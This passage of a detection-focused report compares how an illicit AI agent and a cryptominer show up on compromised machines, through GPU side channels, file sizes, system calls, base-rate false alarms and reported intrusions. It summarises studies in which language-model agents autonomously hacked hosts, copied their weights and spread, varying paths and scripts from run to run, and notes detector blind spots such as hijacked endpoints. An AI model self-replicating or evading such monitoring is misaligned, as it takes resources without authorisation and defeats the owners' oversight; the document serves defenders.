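Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, ran real language models on an H200 GPU with a current probe clamped around its power cable. They recorded the signal 10 million times a second, for five seconds at a time. Their recordings of undisguised workloads cover training and inference for 17 models with 4 to 21 billion weights, as well as 25 non-AI workloads, including an idle GPU and programs that repeat a single operation, such as sorting or reading memory at random.

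A random forest sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, and Gargiulo and Kulp tested it on language models that it hadn't seen in training. Always choosing the commonest class would have scored 55%. Unlike Rahman and Tajdari's headline figure, this one does depend on separating inference from other work. The paper also reports an F1 score, which combines the share of a class that the detector finds with the share of its labels that are right. The average over the three classes was 0.955. Even if the other two had been perfect, the score for inference must have been at least:

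3 × 0.955 − 2 = 0.865

None of the programs was a miner, but two did similar work. One multiplied matrices of 8-bit integers, which is the core of Pearl mining, and the other read memory at random, much like the main loop of Ethash. Gargiulo and Kulp counted both as non-AI work. The result is therefore some evidence that a language model's electrical pattern differs from that of matrix multiplication alone, even though the model spends most of its time multiplying matrices. The difference must lie in how the current varies, because the classifier ignores the absolute strength of the signal. A real Pearl miner also adds noise to its matrices and hashes the results, which would change its pattern in ways the experiment didn't cover.

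The inference recordings are also incomplete. They contain only prefill, in batches of up to eight 512-token texts, repeated without a break. They omit decode, which took more than 90% of inference time in the agents that Yuan and colleagues measured, and the pauses while an agent waits for its tools.

Such a probe might not need a high sampling rate. When Gargiulo and Kulp reduced theirs to about 38,000 samples a second, accuracy fell only to 94.6%. The three-dollar magnetic sensor that Xiao and colleagues used to find miners records at almost the same rate. One cheap sensor could plausibly be used to look for both workloads, although Xiao's measures the field at the computer's case instead of at the cable, so the accuracy may not hold. Gargiulo and Kulp have released their recordings, which would let other researchers compare inference directly with 8-bit matrix multiplication.

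### Which readings separate them

No single measurement distinguishes every miner from every language model. For example, Pearl miners used less than 4 GB of memory, while the miners in Tanana's test filled at least 96% of a 12 GB card. A defender who looked for low memory use would find the Pearl miners but miss the ones in Tanana's test. The table below therefore compares workloads in pairs.

| Pair | Readings most likely to separate them | Evidence |
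|---|---|---|
| Pearl miner and a model generating text | Memory-bandwidth use and memory occupancy | Miner measured; model's memory measured elsewhere and its bandwidth predicted |
| Pearl miner and a model reading long prompts | Memory occupancy and how long the heavy load lasts | Measured separately, on different cards |
| Ethash miner and a model generating text | Tensor-core activity and brief bursts of prefill | Predicted |
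| Steady GPU miner and a single agent | Variation in GPU load | Measured separately, on different cards |
| Steady GPU miner and a busy model server | Depends on the coin; variation in load is unlikely to help | Not tested |
| Monero miner and a model, both on the CPU | Traffic to ordinary RAM | Predicted |

The standard driver readings include memory occupancy and variation in load, but measuring tensor-core activity and the volume of memory traffic requires the profiling counters. For a defender with only the standard readings, power at a given level of utilization may be the best sign of whether a program is limited by arithmetic or by memory. It would help distinguish a Pearl miner from a model in decode, but it would help much less with an Ethash miner, because Ethash mining and decode are both memory-bound.

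Monfared and colleagues used another approach for cases where the readings themselves can't be trusted. They ran hashing puzzles like those used in mining on a GPU that was also running language-model inference. A verifier sends the GPU a puzzle and times the answer, which takes longer when the card is doing other work. A delay can reveal that something is using the GPU, but either a miner or a language model could cause it.

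### The missing experiment

No published study has yet run real miners and real language models on the same cards and reported the readings for each. *Empirical Evaluation of Machine Learning for Cloud Cryptojacking Detection* (2026) reports that there does not appear to be a public dataset even of cryptojacking alone recorded in the cloud, and tests its six detection methods on two other public datasets instead.

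Rahman and Tajdari could get a first answer from their existing recordings by scoring the 36 mining runs against the 264 language-model inference runs. The test would be small, so even if a classifier recognised all 36 mining runs, its true miss rate could be as high as about 8% at 95% confidence. The rate could be higher still if the runs repeat a few mining programs, because they would then not be independent.

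Rahman's next project may offer a better opportunity to compare the two workloads. *Adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors*, a proposal on Manifund, a site where donors fund research, describes a test bench with six RTX 3090s, current and magnetic sensors, microphones and a thermal camera. Rahman plans to rerun the existing machine-learning experiments on it and add new ones. The aim is again to detect hidden training, but the bench would use the same model of card on which Basu measured Pearl.

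To settle the comparison, the experiment would have to include at least one miner limited by arithmetic and one limited by memory. It would have to run the language models both for a single agent, with its pauses, and for enough users to keep the card busy. It would also have to report errors for each program separately, since an average could hide the fact that a detector mistakes every busy model server for a miner.

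## Files, processes and system calls on the host

A GPU reading can show that a card is busy but not how the program using it got onto the machine. The operating system provides more direct evidence because it stores the program's files, tracks running processes and handles system calls, which are a program's requests to open a file, start another program or send data over a network. Miners and language models can look alike on a GPU, but a language model's files are thousands of times larger than a miner's.

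### Megabytes for a miner, gigabytes for a model

MalwareBazaar (2025), a public database of malware samples, holds a Linux copy of XMRig that is 8.3 MB, or 3.05 MB when packed. Debian's compressed XMRig package is 1.4 MiB in NLUUG's mirror of the archive. RandomX also needs a 2 GB dataset, which the miner builds in RAM instead of storing in a file.

A model's files take up about as much space on disk as its weights do in VRAM. Qwen3.6-27B, a 2026 model small enough for one data-centre GPU, has 27 billion weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model at the end of 2026, has 2.8 trillion, according to Moonshot AI's download page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*. NVIDIA lists 4-bit weights for the earlier Kimi K3, so 4 bits per weight is a realistic assumption for K3.1 Pro.

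| Files | Size | Time to copy at 1 gigabit per second |
|---|---|---|
| XMRig | 8.3 MB | Under 0.1 seconds |
| Qwen3.6-27B at 4 bits | 13.5 GB | 1.8 minutes |
| Qwen3.6-27B at 16 bits | 54 GB | 7.2 minutes |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro at 4 bits | 1.4 TB | 3.1 hours |

Kimi's weights alone would require 18 H100s with 80 GB each, or a server with eight B200s. An intruder is much more likely to run a model the size of Qwen3.6-27B, unless they have broken into a large AI cluster.

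The weights also need a runtime, the software that loads them and answers requests. One runtime, vLLM, depends on a large machine-learning library and NVIDIA's GPU libraries. A full installation usually takes several gigabytes, hundreds of times the size of XMRig. Smaller runtimes exist, so a host without vLLM could still be running a model.

Language-model inference uses the disk mostly during installation, which writes the weights once, and at each launch, which reads them once. After that the GPU works from VRAM, and disk activity can be as low as a miner's. The weight files normally stay on disk, so a search for very large files can find a model that is idle or switched off, when GPU readings show little or nothing.

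### What two self-copying agents needed

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports Palisade Research experiments in which an agent installed the model's weights, vLLM and the agent software on every machine it reached. The largest model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, ran on two H100s, and its weights took up about 119 GB, or roughly one byte per parameter. Qwen3.6-27B needed only one 80 GB A100.

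Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes. Moving 119 GB within an hour requires at least 33 MB a second on average, which would stand out on many office networks but not in a data centre that moves models every day. In one test, Qwen3.6-27B installed itself on three more machines, one after another, in 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes each.

Failed installations also left traces. In a separate set of runs with Qwen3.6-27B, the agent got the weights onto the target 27 times but started vLLM only 16 times. The other 11 attempts left a model on the disk that never ran, so a defender watching only the GPU would have missed them.

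Air and colleagues warn that the agent varied its copying method, folder names, startup scripts and configuration from run to run. In some runs it downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, where many AI developers get theirs. The weights and the runtime were much the same across runs, so searching for files by size or content should work better than searching for particular paths.

Guan and colleagues' worm needs its model only on the machines that answer queries for the rest. The model is compressed to fit on a single 80 GB GPU. The other machines hold only the worm's code and supporting software. Five of the 33 machines in the test network were designated as GPU hosts, so by design the other 28 would never hold any weights.

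To save hardware, Guan and colleagues served the model for all 15 runs of the main experiments from a shared pool of 30 GPUs outside the test network, so it didn't run on any of the 33 hosts. They tested local installation separately, on the five designated hosts with real GPUs attached. The worm set up a working local model in 22 of 32 attempts (68.8%) and copied itself without one in 30 of 32 (93.8%). The model was thus the hardest part to install, and a miner has no comparable component.

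On a machine without a GPU, a defender would have to look for the agent's processes and its queries to another machine. The queries are mostly text, and at about four bytes per token, even an 80,000-token history is only 320 kilobytes. That volume of traffic is unlikely to attract attention, but a regular exchange between two machines that normally have no contact might.

The worm left other evidence, including regular connections to unusual ports, new login keys, and the same credentials in use on one machine after another. Guan and colleagues deliberately gave it no means of hiding, so a real intruder's agent might leave less evidence. The worm was also slow, taking hundreds of requests to the model for each target and about five days to reach half the network.

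### A steady process and a changing family of processes

According to Park and colleagues, a running miner connects to a mining pool, checks how much processor time and memory it can use, fetches a job and starts hashing. When it finds a valid result, it sends the result to the pool and fetches another job. A single long-lived process can do all of this.

The malware around the miner is often more active than the miner itself. Of the 123 real samples that Park and colleagues ran, 40 used cron, the Linux job scheduler, to restart the miner if someone stopped it. Another example changed its process ID every few seconds. These behaviors help the miner keep running, but they also give the defender more to find, such as an unexplained cron entry.

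An agent with a local model has at least two long-running processes, the model runtime and the agent software, and starts a new process for most of the commands it runs. The desktop agents that Zheng and colleagues tested spent nearly four minutes of an average 11-minute task on tools, enough time for about 40 to 55 typical shell commands. At that rate, an agent working for 24 hours would run at least 5,000 commands.

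The names of these processes do little to distinguish an agent from an administrator, because both use the same shells, scripting languages and download tools. Knowing which process started which is more useful. An administrator's shell normally descends from a login session, so a shell that descends from a web server, or from agent software that nobody installed on purpose, needs an explanation whatever command it runs.

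The two workloads also differ in their network traffic. A miner has to keep communicating with its pool, though Park and colleagues note that private pools, unusual ports and encryption have made fixed blocklists less effective. A local model can receive requests from another process on the same machine without using the network. The agent's actions, such as logging in to other machines or fetching files, do create network traffic, but it changes with the task.

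### Recognising miners by their system calls

Park and colleagues built CryptoGuard to detect miners on Linux cloud machines from the system calls that programs make. It records the calls with eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, pre-checked programs inside the kernel, so it doesn't need to change the software it monitors. CryptoGuard first counts the calls from all programs on a machine together, and a neural network classifies the machine as suspicious or not. If the machine is suspicious, a second network analyzes the recent sequence of calls from each process to find the miner.

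The first stage keeps its counts in a Count-Min Sketch, a table with several rows of counters. Each row uses a different hash function to assign every type of call to one of its counters. Two types can share a counter, which makes the count too high, so CryptoGuard reads one counter from each row and keeps the lowest value. For an error rate ε and a probability δ of exceeding it, the table needs:

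counters per row = *e* ÷ ε, and rows = ln(1 ÷ δ), both rounded up

Here *e* is about 2.718. With ε at 0.01 and δ at 0.1, the table has 272 × 3 = 816 counters. Linux has fewer than 400 types of system call, so counting each type exactly would take less space. The saving must come mainly from keeping one table per machine instead of one per process.

Hashing needs no system calls, so the system-call counts reflect what the mining software does around it. Samples based on XMRig often used a call that gives up the processor so that other threads can run. Samples from the Sysrv family mostly used one that sets how a program responds to signals from the system. This workload signature comes from particular programs, so it may not carry over to a miner with different code. The processor events that Gangwal and colleagues counted came from the mining algorithm instead.

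Park and colleagues ran the samples on virtual machines alongside three web servers and two databases under heavy load. They tried two types of neural network at each stage. The average F1 score was 96.12% for finding suspicious machines and 92.26% for identifying the miner's process, where one network scored 96.67% and the other 87.86%.

CryptoGuard did especially well against miners that limit their own load, a tactic that defeated Tanana's GPU rules in two of ten cases. These miners make fewer system calls, but apparently in much the same pattern. CryptoGuard still scored about 98% when miners used only 12.5% of the CPU. A detector based on CPU usage scored 98% when they used at least half the CPU, but only 33% when they used a quarter or less.

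Three features of the test make these scores less impressive. Of the 123 samples, 100 came from the Sysrv family. For the first stage, Park and colleagues trained on the first 168 seconds of each five-minute recording and tested on the last 90, so every miner in the test had already appeared in training. The harmless programs included no AI software.

The monitoring overhead depends on how busy the machine is. The paper's headline figure of 0.06% comes from a nearly idle host, where monitoring raised CPU use from 0.29% to 0.35%. On busy machines, web servers and databases used about 11% more CPU time with monitoring on. A full check took about 85 seconds, mostly to collect system calls, which is fast enough to catch a miner.

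### Would the same detector catch an agent?

CryptoGuard might well classify a language model as harmless. A runtime such as vLLM waits for requests, processes them and replies, much like the web servers in the harmless group. However, the system call that gives up the processor could make CryptoGuard more likely to flag the model as a miner, because many parallel programs use that call while their threads wait for one another.

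The agent's commands raise a different problem, because the second stage examines at least 30 seconds of calls from each process and a typical shell command finishes much sooner. Park and colleagues also grouped processes by name, which would mix an agent's downloads with an administrator's. They acknowledge that malware can weaken this stage by spreading its work over many child processes, which an agent does routinely. The first stage would be less affected because it counts every call on the machine.

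Some evidence suggests that the method can learn to recognise other kinds of malware. After Park and colleagues added recordings of Mirai, a program that enlists devices into a remotely controlled network, the better of the two neural networks identified it with an F1 score of 98.46%. But Mirai runs fixed code, whereas an agent may do different things on different machines, so recordings of one task may be a poor guide to another. The runtime would be a more consistent target for detection than the agent's actions.

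### Calls to the GPU driver

A program that uses a GPU also has to call the driver, the part of the operating system that manages the card. Gogela (2025), of the security company Trend Micro, used eBPF to record these calls on NVIDIA hardware and presented the method at the Linux Plumbers Conference in *Fingeprinting GPU workloads with eBPF*. The method combines the order, frequency and timing of the calls into a fingerprint for each workload.

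The examples included training, inference and mining, so this work is closer to the comparison needed here than most detector tests are. Gogela reports that the fingerprints were distinct and reproducible and identified workloads "with high accuracy". The published description is only an abstract, which omits the accuracy figure, the GPU model, the number of recordings and whether the inference involved language models. It supports the idea that driver calls can separate mining from inference, but it doesn't provide enough detail to estimate how often they would.

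Each driver call comes from a particular process, so a defender could in principle use these calls to separate an intruder's program from the owner's work on the same GPU. Power and temperature readings are less useful for this because they combine the effects of everything running on the card.

The method doesn't show what happens inside the GPU. According to the 2025 Linux Plumbers Conference abstract *Extending eBPF to GPU Device Contexts*, tools of this kind treat the GPU as a black box and reveal little about stalls or memory traffic. These readings best distinguish prefill from decode. Once a program is set up, it can send much of its work to an NVIDIA GPU without calling the kernel driver each time, so the calls may reveal more about how the program prepares and manages its work than about the work itself.

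The layer of NVIDIA's software that turns a program's requests into commands for the card is also closed to inspection. NVIDIA did publish the source code of its kernel driver in 2022, which led to a growing body of research, including forensic work on malicious GPU activity, according to *Revealing NVIDIA Closed-Source Driver Command Streams for CPU-GPU Runtime Behavior Insight* (2026).

A Monero miner or a language model running on the CPU would make no GPU driver calls, so a defender would have to rely on ordinary system calls and the files on disk.

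### Known miners and ordinary AI software

A scanner that finds XMRig can usually identify it by name. Several public detection rules written for XMRig matched the sample in MalwareBazaar, although only 18 of 36 antivirus engines flagged it. URLhaus (2022), a database of web addresses that spread malware, has listed the official download of one XMRig version since March 2022. XMRig also has lawful users, as its Debian package shows, so a match proves that the program is present but doesn't prove that someone is stealing computing power. This distinction hardly matters on most company servers, where nobody has a legitimate reason to mine.

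An illicit agent can consist entirely of software that many organisations use on purpose. Moonshot AI's page gives the standard commands for installing vLLM and starting the model, which an authorised user would also type. Air and colleagues used two publicly available coding tools, Codex CLI and Qwen Code CLI, as the agent software for their open-weight models. A scanner can identify all of these programs, but treating them as malware would also flag developers who use them at work. The weights are no more suspicious, since they are data files that anyone can download.

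An illicit agent's behaviour is ambiguous because administrators and their automated tools also scan networks, add login keys and run scripts on many machines. An authorised coding agent starts the same kinds of short-lived processes as an illicit one, at similarly irregular intervals. A miner's behaviour is much narrower, and few legitimate programs on a server contact a mining pool.

A defender looking for an illicit agent therefore needs to know which machines the organisation has approved to run models, which accounts may install them and which agents may open a shell. If an accounting server isn't approved, a 54 GB model on it is strong evidence of misuse even if every file is genuine. A defender who has no such list can't tell whether the same model on a research server is authorised. A miner is easier to judge because finding one is usually enough to show misuse.

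The agent's larger traces also help defenders only if someone looks for them in time. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 report by the security company Mandiant that put the median time to detect an intrusion at 10 days, and both experimental agents spread faster than that.

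## False alarms on machines with different normal work

A detector can identify a workload correctly without showing whether anyone stole the computing power, because the same language model may be authorised on one server and illicit on another. Similarly, where many healthy people carry the malaria parasite, a blood test can correctly find it in a patient whose fever has another cause. *Utility of the detection of Plasmodium parasites for the diagnosis of malaria* therefore separates finding the parasite from diagnosing the illness, which depends on how common infection is locally. How strongly a detector's reading suggests theft likewise depends on how often authorised programs on that machine produce the same reading.

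### How much a reading proves

The likelihood ratio measures the strength of a reading as evidence:

likelihood ratio = probability of the reading if the load is illicit ÷ probability of the reading if the load is authorised on that machine

A likelihood ratio of 1 means that the reading is equally likely whether or not the machine is running the target workload, so it isn't evidence either way. For an alarm, the ratio is the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate. *Likelihood ratios*, a guide for doctors, writes this as sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity). The ratio depends on both the detector and the machine. *Advancing diagnostic certainty in Alzheimer’s disease* warns that the ratios for medical tests also vary with the setting and the patient.

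To find out how likely theft is after an alarm, the defender also needs to know how likely it was beforehand:

odds of theft after the alarm = odds before the alarm × likelihood ratio

Suppose that one load in 1,000 is illicit, and that a detector catches 98.9% of illicit loads and wrongly flags 3.06% of authorised ones. These rates come from Rahman and Tajdari's classifier, which separates AI training from everything else, so they give only a sense of scale. Even with a likelihood ratio of about 32, only about 3% of the detector's alarms would be real. Among 100,000 loads, it would catch 99 of the 100 illicit ones and also flag 3,057 of the 99,900 authorised ones.

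Catching every illicit load would leave the share of alarms that are real at about 3%, whereas cutting the false-alarm rate by 90% would raise it to 24%. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, reached the same conclusion about intrusion alarms in general. His hypothetical site produced a million log entries a day, 20 of them from intrusions. Even a detector that caught all 20 would need a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. Axelsson expected a security officer who saw mostly false alarms to start ignoring all of them.

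Requiring a second detector with the same rates to go off as well would raise the share of alarms that are real to about 51%, but only if the two detectors made their mistakes independently. Mistakes on two readings from the same GPU are rarely independent, because an authorised program that resembles mining in one 30-second stretch will probably resemble it in the next.

### The same alarms on a model server

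On a server whose owner runs language models, even a perfect inference detector is almost useless for finding theft, because the owner's models set it off whether or not an illicit agent is also running one. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, so an alarm leaves an estimated one-in-1,000 chance of theft unchanged.

A reading at a single moment is slightly more informative, because the owner's model is often waiting for requests. In the academic cluster that Lei and colleagues monitored, programs that answered live requests were nearly inactive for 61% of the time they were loaded, so a randomly timed check would find the owner's model at work 39% of the time. Even if an illicit agent never paused, a check would be at most 1 ÷ 0.39, or about 2.6, times as likely to find it at work as to find the owner's model at work.

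Mining is different because almost nobody authorises it on a model server. If the owners of one server in 10,000 did, a perfect mining detector would have a likelihood ratio of 10,000, and an alarm would raise a prior probability of one in 1,000 to 91%. Real detectors have lower ratios because they make mistakes. The average error rates of Xiao and colleagues' magnetic detector give a ratio of about 318. If those rates held on a model server, 24% of alarms would be real at the same prior probability.

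Pearl has weakened the assumption that GPU mining is unauthorised, at least on rented GPUs. Basu reports that after the public release of Pearl's mining software, utilization of budget rental GPUs rose from 57% to 94%, and their prices rose 38%. If miners account for the whole increase, they rent at least 37 of every 94 rented GPUs, or 39%. Mining on such a GPU then has a likelihood ratio of at most about 2.5 as evidence of unauthorised use, and the rental company would need to check who is paying.

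This may not last. Tom's Hardware (2026) reported that returns per card were already falling steeply as more miners joined. But companies could also mine with their own AI work, as Komargodski and colleagues intended, and Together AI, a cloud provider for AI developers, has announced a partnership with Pearl. If owners of model servers did this, a mining alarm would mean little on their machines too. There is little sign of this so far, since Basu found no useful AI computation in the network.

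### What legitimate GPU use looks like

Perlmutter, a supercomputer at a US government research centre, has 1,792 GPU nodes (individual computers) with four A100s each. In *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data*, Cankur, Austin and colleagues analysed 75,703 jobs that ran on Perlmutter in March 2025, using readings taken every ten seconds.

Cankur and colleagues used a roofline model to estimate that 81% of the jobs on Perlmutter were memory-bound. Ethash mining and language-model decoding are memory-bound too, so a detector that recognised this trait perfectly would flag them only 1.2 times as often as it flagged ordinary jobs. Steady load is also common among the busiest jobs. The study measured unsteadiness as one minus the ratio of average to peak utilization, so a constant load scores zero. Among jobs that averaged more than 70% utilization, 88.9% scored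 below 0.30. This is partly built into the measure, because utilization can't exceed 100% and a GPU that averages 70% therefore can't score above 0.30. Even so, flagging every busy, steady GPU would cause many false alarms on scientific jobs.

Very high utilization is less common. About 85% of the jobs ran on a single node, and the median job among these averaged 38% utilization, far below the miners' 92% in Tanana's test.

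The type of arithmetic is a better clue. About 63% of the jobs used 64-bit floating-point numbers, which much scientific software needs but miners and language models generally don't. Only 9.5% used the tensor cores without any 64-bit work, as a language model probably would, so that pattern has a likelihood ratio of up to 11. Another 5.9% used only the units for 32-bit and integer arithmetic, as a hash miner should, for a ratio of up to 17. If one job in 1,000 were illicit, ratios that high would raise the probability that a matching job is illicit to between 1% and 2%. An administrator could use these patterns to decide which jobs to check first, but they aren't enough evidence to accuse anyone.

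High memory use is weaker evidence. Of the jobs that specifically requested 80 GB cards, 20% filled at least 80% of the memory at some point. A vLLM server that reserves 90% of the memory would also cross that threshold, so it is about five times as likely to do so as one of these jobs.

Cankur and colleagues excluded staff jobs, jobs shorter than three minutes, jobs with average utilization below 1%, and readings that matched no job. These exclusions make sense for a study of scientific work, but a defender would want to keep the last two groups. The low-utilization jobs could include a model that is loaded but idle, and the unmatched readings could come from a GPU that is busy when nobody has reserved it.

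Commercial GPUs are often less busy. *FlexPipe* (Lin, Peng and colleagues, 2025) studied an Alibaba cluster of 468 GPUs used only for inference. Compute utilization averaged 17%, with a median of 9%, while memory occupancy averaged 43%. *gKSM* (2026) found a similar imbalance in public Alibaba data, where a single model instance occupied about half the GPU's memory but its compute use peaked at around 20%. High memory use with little computation is therefore normal on many model servers, although it might suggest a hidden model on another machine.

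*2026 State of Kubernetes Resource Optimization* (Gil, 2026) reports the lowest figure, an average GPU utilization of 5% in cloud clusters managed with Kubernetes, software that distributes programs across many machines. One cluster of 136 H200s sustained 49%. Gil's company, Cast AI, sells software that reduces this waste. According to Cast AI's *2026 State of Kubernetes Optimization Report* (2026), the data come from organisations that had not yet switched on the company's automation. Organisations that look for such a product may waste more than most, so the true average utilization could be higher.

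A sudden heavy load can be normal even on a machine with low average use. In the Alibaba inference cluster, one reading in 20 was above 80%. *Valve* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how inference at the Chinese technology company Tencent often switches between idle and fully busy, because operators keep enough GPUs for peak demand. Normal memory use also varies between sites. *Harvest* (2026) cites a cluster for language-model development in which half the GPUs were using more than 75% of their memory. A memory alarm tuned to Alibaba's cluster would go off constantly there.

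### Five hosts compared

No study has tested both workloads on all five of these hosts, so the table gives judgements based on the evidence above.

| Host | Load that stands out more | Most useful reading | How sure a defender can be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office PC | Miner | Constant CPU load outside working hours | Fairly sure of a miner, less sure of a model |
| CPU-only web server | Both, about equally | CPU load that doesn't follow visitor numbers | Fairly sure that something is wrong, but not what |
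| Idle GPU workstation | Miner, by a small margin | GPU power for a miner, memory occupancy for a model | Very sure if the owner wasn't using the GPU |
| Shared research cluster | Miner, slightly | Type of arithmetic, then job records | Unsure from hardware readings alone |
| Server already running models | Miner | Missing idle periods, then process and network records | Moderately sure of a miner, almost no evidence of illicit inference |

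Few programs on an office PC keep the processor busy all night. Updates, backups and virus scans can run for a long time, but they finish, so a load that returns every night and lasts until morning is good evidence of mining. A language model is no longer unusual on such a machine, because Chrome can install Gemini Nano, a small Google model, in the background. According to 9to5Google (2026), the model takes up about 4 GB in a file called "weights.bin". Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome* explains that the browser estimates the GPU's speed and then chooses a version of the model to suit it.

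A search for multi-gigabyte model files would therefore set off false alarms across an office. The defender would have to exclude Chrome's copy and look for other models, or for inference that continues when nobody is at the keyboard. An illicit agent may also use the PC without storing a model on it, as Guan and colleagues' worm did on weak machines, and hardware readings would then reveal very little.

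A Monero miner that uses half the processor would stand out on a CPU-only web server, since Gil reports average CPU utilization of 8% in cloud clusters. A language model would stand out almost as much, because it runs so slowly on a CPU. On the eight-core desktop in the earlier example, reading 2,000 tokens and writing 300 takes about 55 seconds. If the agent then waits ten seconds for a command, the CPU is busy 85% of the time, compared with 36% for the GPU in the RTX 3090 example. The pauses that distinguish an agent from a miner on a GPU therefore take up a much smaller share of the time on a CPU.

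On a web server, real visitors also increase CPU use, so the defender should compare it with the number of pages served. Heavy computation at a quiet hour suggests an intruder, whether the workload is mining or inference. Large model weight files can indicate inference, and a connection to a mining pool can indicate mining.

On a GPU workstation that nobody is using, almost any GPU activity is informative. A miner would raise the GPU's power draw, while a language model waiting for requests would mainly take up GPU memory.

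The miner stands out slightly more than a language model waiting for requests, because people often leave programs open without using them. In Lei and colleagues' cluster, programs in jobs of at least two hours were loaded but inactive for about 19% of their running time, and one in 100 of those pauses lasted more than 14 minutes. Some monitoring rules would also miss the waiting model. *The Missing Adapter Layer for Research Computing* (2026) counts an academic machine as idle if GPU utilization stays below 5% for 30 minutes, so a machine with a loaded model and no requests would count as idle. The owner may also have started a long render or training run, but if the machine has only one or two users, the defender can ask them.

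On a shared research cluster, researchers run so many kinds of programs that neither mining nor language-model inference is easy to recognise from hardware readings. They have legitimate reasons to run language models but rarely to mine, so mining, once identified, is stronger evidence of misuse.

Attributing GPU activity to a user is harder on a shared system like Perlmutter than on a workstation. Perlmutter's GPU readings don't include job numbers, so Cankur and colleagues matched them to jobs by node and time. With that method, an intruder's program on a node reserved by someone else would appear to be part of that person's job. The effect could be large, because 12% of the four-GPU jobs never used three of their GPUs. If a user's jobs have always used one GPU and all four suddenly become busy, the administrator has reason to investigate.

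**Server already running models.** A miner that runs continuously would fill the pauses between the owner's requests, so a GPU that used to be inactive 61% of the time would become busy all day. However, constant use is normal at some companies. Tencent uses the system that Liu and colleagues describe to run less urgent inference in the gaps on 8,054 GPUs. A second program on the GPU is not necessarily suspicious either, since Lin and colleagues found that Alibaba had assigned an average of about two services to each GPU. The miner's program file and network connections would be stronger evidence of mining.

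If vLLM has reserved 90% of an 80 GB card, about 8 GB remain, which is enough for a Pearl miner but not for an 8-billion-weight model at 16 bits. An intruder who wants a capable model would therefore probably hijack the owner's endpoint, which leaves no new program or model file to find.

### Records that show whose load it is

When the load looks normal, the defender needs records of who requested it. According to NVIDIA's *Get Real-Time Visibility into GPU Usage Across Kubernetes Clusters*, most teams that run AI platforms on Kubernetes don't know who is using their GPUs. Keeping hardware readings to compare with such records takes little processing power or storage. Lei and colleagues' monitoring program used less than 0.05% of the CPU, and each server produced 20 to 100 MB of compressed logs a day.

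Job records work well on research clusters, where users reserve GPUs through a scheduler. A busy GPU that nobody has reserved is suspicious almost regardless of what it is running. Suppose that 0.02% of authorised loads and all illicit loads lacked a job record. A missing record would then have a likelihood ratio of 5,000, which would raise the probability that a load is illicit from one in 1,000 to 83%.

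An intruder who uses a stolen account can submit a job with a proper record, so the defender must also check what the job runs. The program's name is weak evidence because users can choose it. *Using Malware Detection Techniques for HPC Application Classification* (Jakobsche and Ciorba, 2024) suggests checking whether a program resembles what the user or their group normally runs, whether it suits the project, and whether it resembles known forbidden software. A sudden change in what a user runs could mean someone has stolen their credentials.

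The comparisons use fuzzy hashes, short codes that stay similar when two files differ only slightly, so a new version of a program still resembles the old one. The classifier achieved an average F1 score of 90% on 5,333 program files, including some from applications it had never seen and had to label as unknown. All the files were legitimate scientific software, so the test didn't measure how well the method would identify a miner.

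Language models pose a further problem because many run through Python, and the system may then record only the name "python". *SIREN* (Jakobsche, Robertsén and colleagues, 2025) addressed this on LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland, by also recording the script's fuzzy hash and the Python packages it loaded. Those packages could reveal a runtime such as vLLM. The trial covered 13,448 jobs from 12 volunteers, but a security system would need to cover every user to catch intruders. Lost messages left gaps in the records of about 0.02% of the jobs.

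Request logs are the best evidence on a model server. If the GPU generates text for an hour and the log contains no requests, another program may be using the GPU or someone may have bypassed the log. When an intruder hijacks an endpoint, their requests usually appear in the log beside everyone else's. The defender then has to look for an unfamiliar account or address, or for a customer whose use has changed sharply. An agent's requests may also stand out because each one repeats a long and growing history.

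Billing records help when an intruder rents new machines through a stolen cloud account, as some reported cases show, but a monthly bill may come too late to prevent much of the cost. Billing records also won't show extra work on a server that the organisation already owns or rents at a fixed price.

With a list of authorised models, the defender can set an alarm that goes off only when an unlisted model runs, which should be rare on a well-managed server. The defender can identify model files by their hashes, so renaming a file won't avoid the alarm. The list can't reveal a hijacked endpoint, because the model there is already approved, so the defender still needs the request log.

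## Reported cases of stolen computing power

Accounts of real thefts show which readings and records revealed the intruders. Most come from security companies or from journalists summarising their work, and they usually explain how an intruder got in more fully than how anyone noticed. The cases cover all four kinds of theft: running a program on the victim's machines, renting new machines through the victim's account, hijacking a model the victim already runs, and using the victim's keys to a commercial model.

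### Models in a victim's cloud

The case that most resembles an illicit agent involves espionage. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (September 2026) covers intruders' use of AI. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that Google observed intruders installing open-weight models in cloud environments they had broken into. Google suspects UNC6508, its label for a China-linked group that spies on academic, medical and military research institutions. Running the models there kept the intruders' prompts away from the monitoring that AI companies apply to their own services.

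Neither SiliconANGLE nor *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* (Ticong, 2026) says which models the group ran, for how long, how Google found them, or whether they ran on the victims' existing machines or on new ones. Ticong does report that Google traced the group's intrusions back to 2023 and that some went unnoticed for more than a year. Ticong adds that research institutions use so much computing power that extra AI work is easy to overlook.

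A model could therefore have run for months before anyone noticed. But Gizmodo quotes Google as writing that UNC6508 "continues to research how to set up and use AI tools", so the group may still have been experimenting.

Google's September report also describes an intruder who rented GPUs at a victim's expense in April 2026. According to Mitchell (2026), in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*, the intruder found an exposed GitHub access token, which works like a password, and used it to enter the victim's cloud account. They then switched on the provider's AI services, installed software for reaching models, started new computing instances and tried to raise the account's GPU quota, the limit on how many GPUs a customer may rent.

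Mitchell says only that the purpose was to run unauthorised AI workloads and doesn't explain how they were discovered. The intruder's steps would have left several records before a GPU ran any workload. A quota request is especially useful to a defender because it goes to the cloud provider, which the intruder doesn't control, and because few customers make one by accident.

### A rented machine that ran nothing

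*LLMjacking* (2026), by the incident-response company Blackpanda, describes a similar attempt in more detail. In June 2026, the infrastructure team of a Singapore logistics group found access keys and service accounts (accounts meant for programs) that nobody had requested. They also found an unfamiliar virtual machine, so large that its cost stood out in the billing data. They withdrew the access, stopped the machine and called in Blackpanda. The response took under two hours.

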